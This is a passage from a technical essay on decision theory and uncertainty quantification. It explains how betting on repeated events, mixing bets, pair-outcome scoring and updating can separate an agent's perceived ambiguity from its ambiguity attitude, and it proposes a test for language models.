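| Savage's trick penny | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.169 |

If the observer knew λ, one bet would be enough to tell these four distributions apart. If λ is unknown, one bet isn't enough, because the flat curve with λ = 2 and the triangle with λ = 4 give the same answer, 0.419.

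No other bet on the toss would separate these two agents either. The first agent values a bet as highly as a sure utility of b − ½ ln E[e^(−2(a − b)θ)]. For the second, the 2 in the exponent becomes a 4, but θ is the average of two independent draws from the first agent's distribution, so the expectation is the square of the first agent's. Squaring doubles the logarithm, and the factor in front falls from ½ to ¼, so the two values are equal for every a and b, even though the first agent's second-order distribution has twice the variance of the second's.

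### Betting on the bias itself

Denti and Pomatto's uniqueness theorem covers attitude as well as belief. An agent's choices determine its second-order distribution, and also its utility function and φ, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of each scale. If φ is a straight line, however, the choices reveal only the mean of the second-order distribution.

The true law must be observable, as a coin's bias is after a long run of tosses, so that the agent can bet on it. In their version of Ellsberg's experiment, somebody opens the urn after the draw, so a state of the world specifies both the colour of the ball and the composition of the urn, and an agent can bet on either.

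Bets on the bias itself can separate the two agents that bets on one toss could not. Suppose we offer each agent a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if the bias is below some number x and one that pays if it is between x and 0.5. The agent with the flat curve is indifferent when x is 0.25, and the agent with the triangle is indifferent when x is about 0.35. These choices depend only on how likely the agent thinks each range is, not on its attitude to ambiguity. Repeating them with other ranges traces out the whole second-order distribution.

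We can then measure the attitude. Both agents think the bias is equally likely to be above or below 0.5. But the agent with λ = 2 is indifferent between winning a prize if the bias is above 0.5 and having a 28% chance of the same prize. The agent with λ = 4 is indifferent when that chance is 17%. Since both agents assign the same probability to this event, the difference must come from φ.

The observer may not know which events resolve the agent's ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto identify them as the events for which the agent obeys the sure-thing principle. An Ellsberg-style agent violates the principle for the event that a green ball is drawn but obeys it for events about the urn's composition. Their main axiom requires that if the agent prefers one act to another conditional on each of the identified events, mixing both acts with the same third act does not reverse the preference.

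This is demanding, and Denti and Pomatto acknowledge that a policy maker facing an unfamiliar problem such as climate change may have no idea which facts would resolve the ambiguity. They suggest that maxmin may suit such cases better because it requires less of the agent. But maxmin fixes the attitude by setting α to 1, and the observer can identify the interval only under that assumption.

### Epstein's objection

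The original smooth model assumed that an agent uses ordinary expected utility for bets on which probability law is correct. In *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) argued that this assumption undermines the model's claim to separate belief from attitude. In Epstein's thought experiment, a ball drawn from a second urn determines the contents of the first. The second urn holds three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in an unknown combination. If r is drawn, the first urn will contain one red, one blue and one green ball. If b is drawn, it will contain one red and two blue, and if g is drawn, one red and two green.

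An agent who avoids unknown odds should make Ellsberg's choices about the labels as well as the colours. If anything, the pattern should be stronger for the labels, because the agent knows less about them. But if the three possible draws are the three laws, an agent in the smooth model evaluates bets on the labels by expected utility, so the model cannot produce Ellsberg's choices about them.

In a variation, the second urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In the first scenario, the agent knows nothing more about the other 60. In the second, it learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 g. The second scenario is less ambiguous, so the agent should be willing to pay more for a bet on blue. But by symmetry it gives each label a probability of one third in both scenarios, so its distribution over the three laws is the same. The model can therefore explain the higher price only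 by changing φ, which makes a change in information look like a change in attitude. Epstein concluded that researchers are not justified in measuring φ with one urn and applying it to another problem.

In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) replied that Epstein had used too short a list of laws. They treat each possible composition of the second urn as a law. In their version, the second urn has six balls, two of them labelled r, so there are five possible compositions. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of these. The second-order distribution narrows, φ stays the same, and the model predicts the choices Epstein found intuitive in both scenarios.

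Epstein had anticipated this reply. If the second urn exists only in the agent's mind, an observer could always explain away a violation of the expected-utility assumption by adding another layer of states. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the list of states should follow from the agent's information, not from the experiment's results.

Their reply works for physical urns, because everyone can list the relevant facts. It helps less with a language model, since the observer may not know what the model is unsure about. If the observer's list leaves something out, giving the model new information may appear to change its attitude to ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto's method reduces this risk by inferring the relevant events from the agent's own choices, but only if the agent satisfies their axioms.

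### Measuring the attitude somewhere else

Another way to separate the two is to measure the attitude where the observer already knows the perceived ambiguity. Suppose we tell an alpha-maxmin agent that an urn of 100 balls contains between 30 and 70 black ones. If it treats exactly that range as possible, h is 0.2. A matching probability of 0.40 for each colour then implies that α is 0.75. If the agent also has a matching probability of 0.40 for each side of the unfamiliar coin, its interval for the coin must also run from 0.3 to 0.7. This method requires the agent to believe what we tell it about the urn, to use the whole range, and to have the same attitude to urns and coins.

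Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under alpha-Maxmin Preference*, also divide the task: one mechanism elicits the agent's set of beliefs when α is known, another elicits α, and a third combines the two. The derivation above implies that the combined mechanism must use more than the agent's values for bets on one event.

*Eliciting second order beliefs* (Bose and Daripa, 2023) uses small changes in prizes to elicit beliefs under the smooth model. It starts from the certainty equivalent of a bet on a coin toss, which is the sure payment the agent finds as good as the bet. The mechanism gives the agent an incentive to report truthfully how fast the certainty equivalent changes as the prizes for heads and tails change. Changing the two prizes in different proportions gives rates that combine the agent's first-order and second-order beliefs in different ways. The paper shows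 that this is enough to make truthful reporting of both uniquely optimal.

The flat curve with λ = 2 shows why the slopes are informative. Suppose utility is linear in money and the agent receives the same amount for heads and tails. Adding a cent to the heads prize then raises the certainty equivalent by half a cent. But if heads pays one unit of utility and tails pays nothing, the extra cent raises it by only about a third of a cent, because the agent gives more weight to coin biases that make tails likely. With Beta(50, 50) instead of the flat curve, the increase would still be almost half a cent.

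The triangle with λ = 4 produces the same surface and therefore the same slopes, so an observer cannot use the slopes to tell it from the flat curve without knowing something about φ. The mechanism therefore also elicits how changes in the prizes affect the certainty equivalent of a mixture of acts. In an earlier version, Bose and Daripa instead elicited the ambiguity-attitude and utility functions. Other mechanisms reward the agent according to information that arrives later.

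Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025) ask in *Identification of smooth ambiguity* what an observer could learn from an investor's demand for financial assets at different prices. Demand alone may not be enough. In one of their examples, two investors have the same beliefs and the same φ but different utility functions, and still buy the same assets at every price. Under one of their versions of the smooth model, the observer can separate risk attitude from ambiguity attitude if one asset has the same distribution of payoffs under every law. An investor's choices between that asset and a risk-free one depend only on attitude to risk. The familiar coin plays the same role here if the agent is sure that it is fair. Identifying the beliefs also requires, roughly, that no law affects the value of the assets in a way that a combination of other laws could reproduce.

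### Mixing bets

*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) measures an agent's willingness to hedge. The agent divides lottery tickets between an event and its complement, such as a coin landing heads or tails. An agent that puts a share x of its tickets on heads wins a fixed prize with probability xq if the coin lands heads and (1 − x)(1 − q) if it lands tails, where q sets the odds. The observer repeats the task for different values of q and pays out on only one of them. If the agent chooses x = 1 − q, it wins with probability q(1 − q) whichever way the coin lands, which removes all the ambiguity.

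The table shows the worst-case chance of winning for a maxmin agent with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

| q | All on heads | All on tails | Full hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.248 |
| 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.120 | 0.210 |

At q = 0.5, the agent puts half its tickets on each side. At q = 0.7, the payoff on heads is high enough that putting every ticket on heads is best even if the probability of heads is 0.4, the lowest in the interval. This agent hedges whenever q is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the observer can recover the interval from the values of q at which it hedges.

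An expected-utility agent with a credence of 0.5 is indifferent among all divisions at q = 0.5, so it may hedge there even though it uses a single probability. At q = 0.55, it puts everything on heads. Schmidt proves that if one of the ambiguity-averse agents in the theorem hedges at two or more values of q, more than one probability affects its choices.

Mixing bets do not avoid the equivalence under alpha-maxmin, because each is a bet on one event. An agent with an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and α = 0.75 would also hedge exactly when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. Schmidt acknowledges that the method cannot separate belief from attitude for agents of this type.

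The amount of hedging can also show that maxmin is the wrong model, in which case the hedging range is not the agent's interval. For example, suppose a smooth agent has the flat curve and λ = 2, and the prize has utility 1. Like the maxmin agent, it hedges when q is between about 0.4 and 0.6, even though it regards every bias from 0 to 1 as possible. But at q = 0.55, it puts about 75% of its tickets on heads, whereas the maxmin agent puts only 45% on heads.

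For a smooth agent, the size of the prize determines what the range measures. Schmidt shows that if the dislike of ambiguity never fades to zero, the range expands towards the full set of biases the agent considers possible as the prize becomes very valuable. That set would not distinguish our two coins, because Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1) both cover every bias between 0 and 1. With a very small prize, the width of the range is approximately the curvature of φ times the variance of the second-order distribution times the utility of the prize. The product of curvature and variance is about 0.167 for both the flat curve with λ = 2 and the triangle with λ = 4.

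An observer can still compare the variances if one agent faces both coins with the same small prize. The curvature and the utility then cancel, so the ratio of the two hedging ranges is the ratio of the variances, about 34 for Beta(1, 1) against Beta(50, 50). The observer would learn how much more uncertain the agent is about one probability than the other, but would not learn either variance. This assumes the smooth model and the same attitude to ambiguity for both coins.

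Schmidt tried mixing bets on 88 students in Frankfurt, with a prize of 10 euros. The events were drawing a blue ball from an urn with 30 blue balls among 90; drawing a dotted ball from the same urn, with the number of dotted balls unknown; a rise in the German stock index; and defection by another participant in a prisoner's dilemma. 82% of the students hedged at two or more values of q for at least one of the last three events, and 32% did so for all three. Hedging was most common for the dotted balls and least common for the blue ones. After the students saw ten draws from the urn, hedging on the dotted balls fell sharply. This is good evidence that the method responds to perceived ambiguity, since seeing draws changes what people know but probably not how they feel about unknown odds.

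The amount of hedging behaved more like an attitude, since differences between people accounted for 72% of its variation and differences between events for only 1%. Only four students always hedged as fully as maxmin predicts, so for most students the hedging range probably understated the range of probabilities they considered. Some students also hedged on the blue balls, even though they knew the chance of drawing one, so hedging can have causes other than ambiguity, such as confusion or inexperience with probability.

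### Ambiguity experiments on language models

Published experiments on language models have mostly used simpler choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one that depended on an unknown mix. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before answering. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in the most detail. On bets with known chances, it behaved almost exactly like an agent that maximizes expected money, and it showed little sign of loss aversion. A general aversion to risk therefore does not explain why it avoided the unknown mix.

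A choice rate near 100% shows which bet the model prefers, though, not how strongly. If the two bets have the same expected value, an agent will choose the known chance every time whether h(2α − 1) is 0.001 or 0.1. To measure this product, researchers would have to lower the known chance until the model switched. They would also have to check that the model avoids the unknown mix whichever colour wins, since otherwise a credence of 0.49 in the winning colour would be enough to explain the choice.

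Tak and colleagues also tried to make the model sad, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity. Earlier research had found that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. The prompt made the model slightly more averse, while the change to its internal activity made it less averse, especially when the prize was large.

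Neither intervention gave the model new information about the odds, which suggests that a model's attitude can change while its information stays fixed. If so, researchers cannot measure a model's attitude once and assume it will be the same under another prompt. But the internal change may instead have altered how wide a range of mixes the model considered, and a drop in h would look the same as a drop in α. It may also have made the choices noisier. Emotional steering made the model slightly less consistent on tests of rational choice, and random errors would pull a choice rate near 100% towards 50%. With the sad prompt, the model may have been working out how a sad person would choose.

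Bets on the composition of the urn could help separate perceived ambiguity from attitude to ambiguity. If steering changes only the attitude, the model should still give the same answers when it compares ranges of compositions, such as whether 0 to 25 black balls is as likely as 25 to 50, but the known chances it accepts in exchange for those bets should change.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests older models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on classic questions from a psychology literature that it traces back to Ellsberg. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs. On the preference questions, more advanced models gave answers that were more like people's and less consistent with expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, and Claude 2 to only one. On the belief questions, more advanced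 models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility made their answers somewhat more rational. These results cover many kinds of preference, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguity, but they support the possibility that a capable model could update its beliefs correctly and still have a human-like attitude to unknown odds.

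Researchers who fit an expected-utility model to such choices may mistake the attitude to ambiguity for something else. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measured how reliably GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the option with the higher expected utility, in problems about insurance claims and in gambles on Ellsberg-style urns. The study does not test for ambiguity aversion, because its statistical model assumes expected utility. A language model that avoids unknown odds could therefore appear in this analysis to have low credences or to choose unreliably.

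Helzner also shows that a quantity can be identified and still be hard to estimate. When all the choices involved uncertain events, different combinations of beliefs and utilities could explain the same choices, and realistic amounts of data provided little information about either. Adding choices with known chances made the utilities identifiable in principle, but narrowed the estimates by less than 1% compared with adding the same number of ordinary choices. Separating ambiguity attitude from perceived ambiguity adds at least one more unknown, so it is likely to need more data or better-chosen bets.

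### Is the model reciting a famous paradox?

Language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of Ellsberg's urns. A model that avoids the unknown urn may have learned from these descriptions that people choose the known one, without representing how uncertain the odds are. Near-complete aversion fits this explanation well because a memorized answer would be almost the same every time, whereas Schmidt's students varied a great deal.

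Recitation might also explain the opposite trends Bini and colleagues found. Textbooks usually present human answers to questions about beliefs as mistakes and give the correct answer, but they often treat ambiguity aversion as understandable. A model that had learned this literature better would give more correct answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more human-like, and that larger models are better at finding the statistically correct answer. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

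The steering results count slightly against pure recitation, because there is no obvious reason why a memorized answer should change more when the prize is larger. But noise could explain part of that change, which Tak and colleagues studied in detail in only one small model.

A model that learned from books to avoid unknown odds might still have a real attitude to ambiguity, just as a person can learn caution from reading. Adding evidence would help to distinguish such an attitude from a repeated textbook answer, as it would for a reaction to the phrase "unknown bias", but the problem should also be unfamiliar. Researchers could replace the urn with two suppliers, one with a long record of delivering on time half the time and one with no record. They could then lower the first supplier's on-time rate until the model switched to the second, and repeat the test after adding 5, 50 and 500 past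 deliveries to the second supplier's record, about half of them on time. If second-order uncertainty drives the model's choices, the on-time rate at which it switches should rise towards 50% as the second supplier's record grows. A model that was only repeating the usual answer to Ellsberg's problem might show no preference between the suppliers.

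## Bets on repeated events and pairs of outcomes

An expected-utility agent bets on one toss of a coin as if the coin's bias were the mean of its second-order distribution over possible biases. Its bets on two tosses of the same coin also depend on that distribution's spread, so an observer can use them to measure how unsettled the agent's probability is, even if the agent has no aversion to unknown odds.

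### The price of two heads

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the next two tosses both land heads. An agent that knew the bias θ would give this a probability of θ². An agent that doesn't know θ averages θ² over its second-order distribution. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − m², where m is the mean, so

P(two heads) = E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ).

The fair price of the ticket is the squared credence plus the second-order variance. Both models have a credence of 0.5, so the first term is 0.25. The variance adds 0.0025 for the model with Beta(50, 50) and 0.083 for the model with Beta(1, 1), so the prices are about 0.252 and 0.333. The price for Savage's trick penny is 0.5. If the agent isn't risk-neutral, its matching probabilities give the same numbers, provided the prize is worth the same to it however the coin lands.

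The spread matters because the graph of θ² curves upward. A coin with a bias of 0.9 has an 81% chance of two heads, and a coin with a bias of 0.1 has a 1% chance. An agent that thinks these two biases equally likely gives two heads a probability of 41%, compared with 25% for an agent certain that the coin is fair.

The observer has to know the credence accurately to subtract its square. An agent that is certain the bias is 0.52 will pay 0.27 for a ticket on two heads, and an observer who assumes a credence of 0.5 will mistake the extra 0.02 for variance. A ticket that pays if the two tosses match reduces this error. Its fair price is m² + (1 − m)² + 2Var(θ), or 0.505 for the first model and 0.667 for the second. The agent that is certain of 0.52 prices it at 0.501.

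These formulas assume expected utility. The agent from the smooth model with the flat curve and λ = 2 has a matching probability of 0.257 for two heads, so it looks almost as settled as the model with the narrow curve. The observer can detect this because the agent's matching probabilities for heads and tails on one toss sum to 0.84 instead of 1. The matching-tosses ticket is less affected, at 0.646 instead of 0.667, because the chance of a match is at least one half whatever the coin's bias. But a maxmin agent would value that ticket at exactly 0.5 if its interval for the bias included 0.5, however wide that interval was.

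### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

So far we have assumed that the agent has a second-order distribution. De Finetti showed that an observer can instead derive one from the agent's credences about coin tosses if those credences are exchangeable. Credences are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. For example, heads-heads-tails must be as probable as heads-tails-heads.

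De Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that could go on forever. If the agent's credences about such a sequence are exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution over θ for which every particular sequence with k heads in n tosses has the probability

E[θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Here θ is the long-run share of heads. The second-order distribution therefore summarises credences about ordinary events, all of which the agent can bet on. It is redundant for bets on one toss but not for bets on two. This partly answers Savage's worry that the second level was either redundant or the start of a regress.

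*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for decisions. Suppose a forecaster wants to collect as many heads as possible from two coins. It knows that one is fair and that the other always lands on the same side, but not which side. It should try the second coin first, because one toss will reveal how that coin always lands, but it can work this out only by considering more than the next toss.

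Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. With the flat curve, the probability of two heads is 0.333 and the probability of one is 0.5, so a first head raises the probability of a second to 0.667. The formula can fail if the sequence could not continue forever. Suppose a bag holds one card marked heads and one marked tails, and somebody draws both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but two heads are impossible. The formula then gives a variance of −0.25, and a variance cannot be negative. Any price for two heads below the squared credence also implies a negative variance, and an agent that thinks tails is more likely after heads will quote such prices.

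Other kinds of dependence between tosses can look like second-order uncertainty. Suppose an agent is certain that a machine's first toss is fair, and that each later toss has a one-third chance of copying the previous result and is otherwise a new fair toss. The agent's probability of two heads is 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 0.333, the same as under the flat curve. But over three tosses, the agent gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.111 and heads-tails-heads 0.056, while the flat curve gives both 0.083.

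A language model's probabilities need not be exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only if they are. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) adopts exchangeability as a modelling assumption. Mittal and colleagues prove that several transformer designs intended to guarantee exchangeability do not. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that failures of exchangeability rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and proposes measuring how large they are instead of checking only whether they occur. That seems the right approach here too, because a fitted curve may still be a fair approximation if a model's prices change only a little with the order of the tosses, but is meaningless if they change as much as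 those of the copying machine.

### What a fixed number of tosses can identify

A ticket on n heads in a row has a fair price of E[θⁿ], which statisticians call the nth moment of the distribution.

| Heads in a row | Beta(50, 50) | Beta(1, 1) | Trick penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

An observer who can offer any bet on n tosses can identify only the first n moments of the distribution over θ. Given θ, the probability of any event involving n tosses is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, so two distributions with the same first n moments produce the same price for every such bet.

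For example, suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands on its favoured side about 79% of the time, but has no idea which side that is. Its distribution has half its mass at 0.211 and half at 0.789. This looks nothing like the flat curve, but the first three moments are the same, so no bet on three tosses or fewer can distinguish the two agents. A bet on four heads in a row can, because this agent prices it at 0.194 and the agent with the flat curve prices it at 0.200.

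All the moments together determine the distribution, because the bias lies between 0 and 1. In practice, measuring the higher moments requires very precise prices. If a model rounds its prices to the nearest percentage point, bets on two tosses can distinguish our two coins, but can't distinguish Beta(50, 50) from certainty that the coin is fair.

### Scoring forecasts of pairs

The proof that no penalty can reward an honest second-order report assumes that the score depends on a single toss. Two tosses have four possible results, and the agent has an ordinary credence in each. A strictly proper score can therefore elicit all four credences, which determine the mean and variance of the agent's second-order distribution.

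Under the logarithmic score, each model minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probabilities its own curve implies. For the model with the flat curve, these are 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed result. Its expected penalty is 1.330 if it reports them, compared with 1.383 if it reports the probabilities implied by the narrow curve. The model with the narrow curve has an expected penalty of 1.386 if it reports its own probabilities and 1.442 if it reports the other model's.

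The impossibility result also extends to pairs of tosses, which reward a system for reporting its variance honestly but not its full distribution, because distributions with the same mean and variance still have the same expected penalty. A pair doesn't help if the second outcome is a copy of the first. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system trained on duplicated outcomes recovers only its total uncertainty. In the two-coin example, every pair would be heads-heads or tails-tails, and the system would report a variance of 0.25 for both coins.

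### Training models on pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for training neural networks. The method uses two independent answers to each question and trains the network to predict the first, then to predict the second after seeing the first. The paper calls this use of the first answer "cheating". Seeing the first answer doesn't help a network that has already learned how often people give each answer, but it should change the prediction of a network that hasn't.

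If p is the network's probability for an answer and p′ is its probability for the same answer after seeing it once, the estimated variance is p(p′ − p). For the model with the flat curve, this is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5), or 0.083, which is the correct variance for that curve. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network's pair forecasts are calibrated exactly when, among cases the network can't distinguish, the true chances have the mean and variance estimated from its forecasts.

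They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The table compares the variance each method predicted with the actual squared gap between its probabilities and people's choices, summed over the labels. In the harder version, they added extra labels and scrambled the centre of each picture.

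| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks' disagreement | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction (best network) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' predictions differed no more on the harder version, although they were much worse. The pair-trained network's variance rose with its errors. That variance is better evidence of what a network has learned than the width of an evidential curve, because training rewarded accurate variances.

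In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct responses were randomly chosen true statements about the digit, such as that it is even or how to spell it. The model could therefore give a statement a low probability either because it didn't know the digit or because there were many other true things to write. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave "That's the number six" a probability of about 1%. After the model saw that statement as a first answer, the probability rose to about 3%. The researchers used the ratio of the first probability to the second, 0.29, as the model's confidence.

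Johnson and colleagues proved that for a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average confidence. The trained model mostly stayed within this limit. For the same number of responses, rejecting low-confidence statements let through fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But the ratio was sometimes above 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and it occasionally reached 10,000 or more when the first answer was garbled.

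In a third experiment, a model learned to imitate experts who walked across a frozen lake and always avoided a dangerous patch. When the model couldn't see the patch, one expert's route gave it information about the next expert's route, so it had low confidence in any path across the ice. Filtering by confidence left only the paths around the lake.

### From pairs to longer records

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from two outcomes to any number k. Its example is a system that gives a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray shows a bone needing a cast. The scans given this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly not, with the system unable to tell which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the opinions are yes and half are no in both cases. With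 two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports matches the actual distribution of true chances among the cases it treats alike. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k outcomes per case are enough to estimate the first k moments of that distribution. Two outcomes per case are therefore enough to split the variance of an outcome into a part due to randomness and a part due to ignorance. Splitting entropy accurately can take many more outcomes per case, because entropy isn't a simple function of the first two moments.

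They also gave an ordinary image classifier a second-order distribution after training. They sorted CIFAR-10H pictures into 100 groups by the classifier's top label and its probability, then recorded how people's labels varied from picture to picture within each group. Estimates of the randomness in people's labels became more accurate as k grew, and clearly improved beyond k = 2. The pictures where the classifier's ignorance was highest relative to this randomness tended to be unusual views of recognizable objects, while those with the most random labels were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

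This second procedure shows less about the classifier's own state than pair training does. The classifier produced one probability per label, and the researchers built the distribution from people's answers. The procedure assigns the same distribution to every picture in a group.

Foglia and colleagues later adapted pair prediction to numerical quantities and tested it on measurements from wind tunnels, where engineers often repeat an experiment. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* uses the product of two outcomes, which is 1 only when both events occur and therefore averages to the second moment. Its method adds a little noise to a predictor's reports and then estimates how wrong the reported means and variances are. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred times as many pairs make the estimate about ten times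 as precise. The same data can then be used to correct the reports.

Coin-toss experiments on language models have often addressed a narrower question. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) treats each model as giving a single estimate of the bias. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models up to 100 tosses and measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next toss. They acknowledge that this probability gives only the mean of a model's distribution, so they couldn't compare the rest of the distribution with the correct answer.

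### Events without a second draw

Many of the propositions that people ask language models about concern things that can't be repeated. A particular election happens once, and a particular patient's illness has one outcome. A second photograph of the Madrid kiosk would only show the same thing as the first, and a bet on two different kiosks would be about the city's kiosks in general rather than that one kiosk.

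Some apparently single events have natural repetitions. A model that gives a new drug a 50% chance of helping one patient can also set a price for a bet that it helps two similar patients. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people, treating uncertainty about a student's ability as uncertainty about the answers the student has yet to give. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model generate repeated answers to one question in sequence. Such answers can't serve as repetitions of the event, because they are draws from the model and not from the event.

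A bet on two draws can reveal the agent's uncertainty about the bias only if the agent thinks the draws share an unknown cause. If it believes the tosses come from two coins with unrelated biases, its price for two heads is 0.25, however little it knows about either coin. A low price can therefore mean either that the agent is sure of the bias or that it sees no connection between the tosses.

A third explanation, especially likely with language models, is that the model is repeating a textbook answer. Schoolbooks teach that the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5, and a model that applies this rule by rote will look certain of the bias. Textbooks also often use the flat curve for unknown chances, so a model could repeat their answer of one third and look uncertain of the bias without considering the case in front of it.

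### A test to run on a language model

To make rote answers less likely, the test replaces the coin with a device that lights up red or blue whenever someone presses a button. The prompt says that each device has a fixed chance of red and that presses don't affect one another. It then gives one of four backgrounds:

- The device has a record of 98 presses, of which 49 were red.
- Nobody has pressed the device, and its chance of red is unknown.
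- There are two unpressed devices from unrelated makers, each with its own unknown chance, and someone will press each once.
- Nobody has pressed the device, but its maker set the chance of red by drawing a number evenly between 0 and 100%.

In separate conversations, the tester asks for the probability of red on one press and the probability that two presses will show the same colour. The first answer should be about 50% in every case, and the table gives the second.

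| What the model does | Record of 98 presses | No record | Two devices | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from a flat curve and uses the evidence | 50.5% | 66.7% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Assumes a device is fair unless told otherwise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Multiplies by rote | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Writes "two thirds" for any unknown chance | about 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The even draw tests whether the model can do the calculation. If it answers 50% there, its 50% for the device with no record is not evidence of confidence. The two devices test whether its answers take into account when the presses have no common cause.

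A model that uses the evidence need not start from a flat curve, so its answer for the device with no record could be anything above 50%. If it answers 60% and gives red a probability of 50%, the implied variance is 0.05. The tester can also shorten the record. A model that starts from a flat curve should answer 60% after one red and one blue, and about 54% after five of each. A model that reasons in writing may choose the flat curve as a convention, so it is worth also asking for immediate answers.

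Finally, the tester can offer the model a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if two presses of the device with the record give the same result, and the other pays if two presses of the device with no record do. An expected-utility agent with the flat curve should bet on the device with no record, because its chance of winning is 66.7% instead of 50.5%. A model that had only learned to avoid unknown odds would bet on the device with the record.

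## How credences move with evidence, and what a model pays for information

A model's price for a bet on two heads in a row implies how far its credence in heads should rise after it sees one head. An observer can also show the model a head and ask for its credence again. Both of our models begin at 0.5. After one head, the model with the flat curve, Beta(1, 1), moves to 0.667, and the model with the narrow curve, Beta(50, 50), moves to about 0.505.

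For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the credence after one head is

m + Var(θ)/m,

where m is the old credence and Var(θ) is the variance of its second-order distribution. The size of the move therefore reveals the variance, and this is the sense in which resilience measures second-order uncertainty. With a beta curve, a head closes a fraction 1/(a + b + 1) of the gap between the agent's credence and 1. The flat curve closes a third of the gap and the narrow curve closes about a hundredth. From this the observer can work out a + b, which is 2 for the first model and 100 for the second, and which measures how many tosses the agent's existing opinion is worth.

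Outside the beta family, one update isn't enough to identify an agent's prior. An agent may be certain that a coin lands on one side about 79% of the time without knowing which side. Its credence that the next toss will land heads rises to 0.667 after one head and 0.75 after two, as it does for an agent with a flat prior. After a third head, the first agent's credence is 0.778 and the second's is 0.800.

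Measuring an update requires no prizes, so the agent's utility function doesn't matter, but it does require the new assumption that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The price of a bet on two heads depends on the credence the agent now gives to a second head if the first toss lands heads. An observer who shows the agent a head measures the credence it then adopts, and these two credences are equal only if the assumption holds.

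### The price of seeing a toss

An agent that expects evidence to change its credence has a reason to look at that evidence before acting. Suppose a ticket costs 55 cents and pays $1 if the coin's next toss lands heads. Both models have a credence of 0.5 in heads, so both decline the ticket. Then suppose each can first watch one extra toss of the same coin.

The model with the flat curve has an even chance of seeing a head. If it does, the ticket will be worth 66.7 cents to it, so it will buy and expect to gain 11.7 cents. If it sees a tail, it will decline and gain nothing. Watching the toss is therefore worth half of 11.7 cents, or about 5.8 cents. The model with the narrow curve will decline either way, because even after a head the ticket is worth only 50.5 cents to it. It should pay nothing to watch any number of tosses up to 11, because it would take a run of 12 heads to raise its credence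 above 0.55.

The observer learns most when the ticket's price equals the model's own credence, because the value of watching one toss is then exactly the second-order variance. At a ticket price of 50 cents, a toss is worth 8.3 cents to the model with the flat curve and 0.25 cents to the other. At 70 cents, neither model would pay to watch a single toss.

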